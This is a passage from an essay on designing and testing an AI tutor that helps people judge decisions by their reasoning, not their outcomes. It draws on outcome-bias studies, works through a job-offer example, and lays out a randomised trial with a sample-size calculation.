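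The support for this step is indirect. Bui's AI agents abandoned less of their good work when they wrote down their claims before a complaint than after it. The nearest evidence in people is *Overcoming the outcome bias* (Sezer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Its participants judged someone whose fair intentions led to a bad result, someone whose selfish intentions led to a good one, or both together. Judging both together made people give the results more weight, although the researchers had expected it to make them fairer. Drawing attention to the intentions before people learned the results removed the problem.

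One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of fabricating data in other work, which she denies. Her three co-authors say on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind her papers, that she did not collect the data for any of these experiments. Intentions also differ from reasoning, since a kind person can estimate the odds badly.

Sezer and colleagues' findings suggest that learners given a practice case with a lucky gambler and an unlucky but careful investor would find the two outcomes easier to compare than the two lines of thought. The tutor should therefore have learners rate the reasoning before it reveals the outcomes. Showing the same decision with two outcomes is different, because then only luck varies.

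### A reviewer that doesn't know the ending

The AI can write its review before the result exists. For a past decision, the software can withhold the ending.

A tutor should not let people choose what information they see when judging a decision. In the experiment behind *Understanding outcome bias* (2019), people who rewarded others for their effort were swayed by luck even though they could see the effort perfectly. Neither giving people control over the information nor handing the judgement to independent third parties solved the problem.

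Withholding the result also fails if it is in the model's training data. In *Seeing the goal, missing the truth*, GPT-5 rated the tone of an April 2023 text about First Republic Bank, which failed on 1 May. When GPT-5 was told the purpose of the rating, it gave −0.55, which reflected the later failure. Otherwise it gave 0.3, based on the text alone. Changes to the prompt reduced the bias by only about 45%. A tutor therefore shouldn't use famous cases such as the Challenger launch for practice. The learner's own decisions or invented ones are safer.

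### Answering before the AI does

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and required pauses to interrupt quick, habitual judgements. Designers of AI tools have borrowed the idea under the name *cognitive forcing*. One form of it makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then change their minds, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. These last three designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and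 explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy mental effort benefited most.

Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reports an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three versions of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy mental effort, who may be those who most need a tutor.

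These experiments tested decisions people made with an AI at hand, so the case for forcing as a way to teach rests more on studies of learners who explain their own reasoning. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to explain their reasoning moderately improved learning. In their own Othello experiment, people who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages to the coach later finished their unaided games with 1.78 more discs than people who had no coach. That comparison is correlational, since nobody told the players to think aloud.

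The form should also let learners enter "I don't know" before they see the AI's estimate, because people hardly ever choose that option once they have an AI's answer.

A tutor's feedback on an answer is probably more effective if it shows learners how much weight they gave each factor than if it only says "you gave the result too much weight." In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), explanations that compared the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make improved people's own skill more than explanations of the AI's choice alone. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) reports that 19 of 49 people noticed a bias in their own criteria after guidance on how they had decided, compared with three people after feedback that only pointed out their bias.

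### Taking the help away

Since giving hints harms learning less than giving answers, the tutor should begin with questions about the learner's record and give its own estimate only at the end. Over several weeks, it could go from reviewing every decision to reviewing every second one, and finally none. No study has established the best pace for reducing these reviews.

Learners can also keep making a tutor's mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente et al. (2025) had people classify simulated tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic errors on one type of case. After the AI was removed, they still made more errors on that type than people who had never used it. If a tutor always treated bad results as bad luck, its learners might keep excusing real mistakes after the training ended, so experts should check its reviews before learners see them.

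### One review, step by step

Nadia earns $60,000 a year in a secure job, and a start-up offers her $75,000. She compares her earnings over two years. Staying would bring in $120,000. If the start-up survived, she would earn $150,000. If it closed after a year, she would earn $75,000, spend six months without pay and then take a job at $50,000 a year, for a total of $100,000. She puts the chance of survival at 80% and notes that her savings would cover six months. The expected value of the offer is

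0.8 × $150,000 + 0.2 × $100,000 = $140,000

She writes that she intends to accept, and rates the decision 8 out of 10. The AI responds only after she has done this, and asks where she got the 80% chance of survival. She got it from the founder, so the AI suggests that she look for similar companies. She finds 20 that raised about as much money, and 13 of them (65%) were still trading two years later. Using 65% lowers the expected value of the offer to $132,500. The AI also works out that the offer beats staying as long as the chance of survival is above 40%, since 0.4 × $150,000 + 0.6 × $100,000 = $120,000, the value of staying. She accepts the offer.

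A year later the company closes. Nadia ends up with $100,000, which is $20,000 less than if she had stayed. Before the software shows her anything, it asks her to rate her decision again, and she gives it 3. Her old record then appears with a comment:

"You rated this decision 8 last year and 3 today. After checking the 80%, you expected a company like this to close about one time in three. Could you have found out anything last year that would have changed your mind?"

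If she can't think of anything, the lower rating came from the result. But if she remembers that she never asked to see the company's accounts, she has found a real fault, which would have been just as serious if the company had thrived.

The closure is weak evidence about the next offer. Adding her company to the other 20 gives 13 survivors out of 21, or 62%, still well above the 40% she needs. The tutor can tell her this, which is more useful than telling her to ignore results.

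Her friend Omar accepts the same terms from a riskier company. Only 6 of 20 similar companies survived, so his offer is worth 0.3 × $150,000 + 0.7 × $100,000 = $115,000, or $5,000 less than staying. His company thrives and he earns $150,000. The tutor should open a review without being asked and show him that the offer was worth $5,000 less than staying when he accepted it.

These sums leave out a lot, such as whether Nadia was bored in her old job, so she should record that too. A tutor will often have to work with much worse figures than hers. Nadia also had to wait a year for a result, so most of a learner's practice would have to come from invented cases.

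### A test that would count

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on chatbot tutors, warns that a test straight after a lesson, a test some time later and a test on unpractised material support different claims. For this skill, the most useful test would be delayed and use unfamiliar material. For example, learners who practised on decisions about jobs and money could be asked to judge medical decisions and safety incidents a month or more later, without AI.

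Learners would rate the quality of decisions in stories that have either a good or a bad ending, chosen at random. Each story would include every probability that the decider knew, as in Baron and Hershey's experiments. The test would need more than one story, because *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* found that the size of the bias differed between four dilemmas that the same parents judged. Showing the same person both kinds of ending may not spoil the test. *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making* found similar gaps between ratings for good and bad endings when people saw both and when they saw only one (0.37 and 0.42 points on a seven-point scale).

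Volunteers would be assigned at random to one of four groups:

- The first works with the AI tutor.
- The second does the same exercises and keeps the same journal without AI.
- The third takes a human-made course of the same length on outcome bias.
- The fourth gets no training.

The untrained group matters because ratings can change on their own. In *Twin-2K-500*, the gap in ratings between good and bad endings shrank by almost a quarter in about four weeks with no training. Without an untrained group, researchers could mistake such a change for an effect of the tutor.

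### How many people it would take

The debiasing meta-analysis gives a realistic target, an improvement of 0.26 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual significance test, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.26² ≈ 232 people

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance test and the 0.84 to 80% power. Four groups of 232 make 928 people, and if 30% drop out before the final test, the researchers have to recruit about 1,330.

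*Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 32 studies of debiasing methods, which had an average of 232 participants each. A study of that size, split into two groups of 116, has only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.26 standard deviations.

Even the larger trial might not show that the AI tutor is better than the human-made course. If the tutor were better by 0.13 standard deviations, half the target, each group would need about 929 people. The calculation also assumes that each person rates enough stories to measure their bias fairly reliably. If each person rated only one story, detecting a change of 0.26 standard deviations in the ratings would also take about four times as many people.

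In BIT's experiment, people left the AI group faster than the other groups. Researchers would also have to prevent this when testing a tutor, because otherwise the results would come mostly from its most patient users.

### Reciting the principle

A learner could do well on this test without judging decisions any better. After practising on dozens of stories with surprising endings, he might recognise the format, remember that endings don't count and give every decision 5 out of 7. His ratings would show no outcome bias, even though they wouldn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones.

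Some of the stories should therefore describe poor decisions, such as Omar's, so that researchers can check whether learners rate sound decisions higher. In other stories, the outcome should affect the learner's rating, as when an operation fails and the surgeon's skill is unknown. Someone who has only memorised the principle will ignore the failure.

Asking learners whether outcomes should count would add little, as Baron and Hershey's students showed. A better test would have learners watch recordings of two Web of Cash players, a lucky one like Ann and a better planner like Ben, and choose which one will play the next round for them, with real money at stake. Sezer and colleagues' results suggest that this side-by-side choice would be hard.

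But people in a study of decisions may guess what it is about. The most revealing test would hide its purpose, as in the motor-racing case, and use decisions that people have to make anyway. A company could randomly choose which of its sales managers get the tutor, then compare the bonuses that both groups recommend over the following year, without reminding anyone about outcome bias. Some of a salesperson's results depend on luck that the company can measure, such as a large customer going bankrupt. If the training worked, the trained managers' recommendations would depend less on that luck than the other managers' would.

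Field trials are rare. Only five of the 32 debiasing studies in Fasolo and colleagues' review took place in the field. Each manager recommends only a few bonuses a year, so a company running a trial would need a great many managers. It would also have to consider how their own bosses judge them. A manager who expects trouble for rewarding someone with poor sales may judge by results despite knowing that they reflect luck, as some basketball coaches may.
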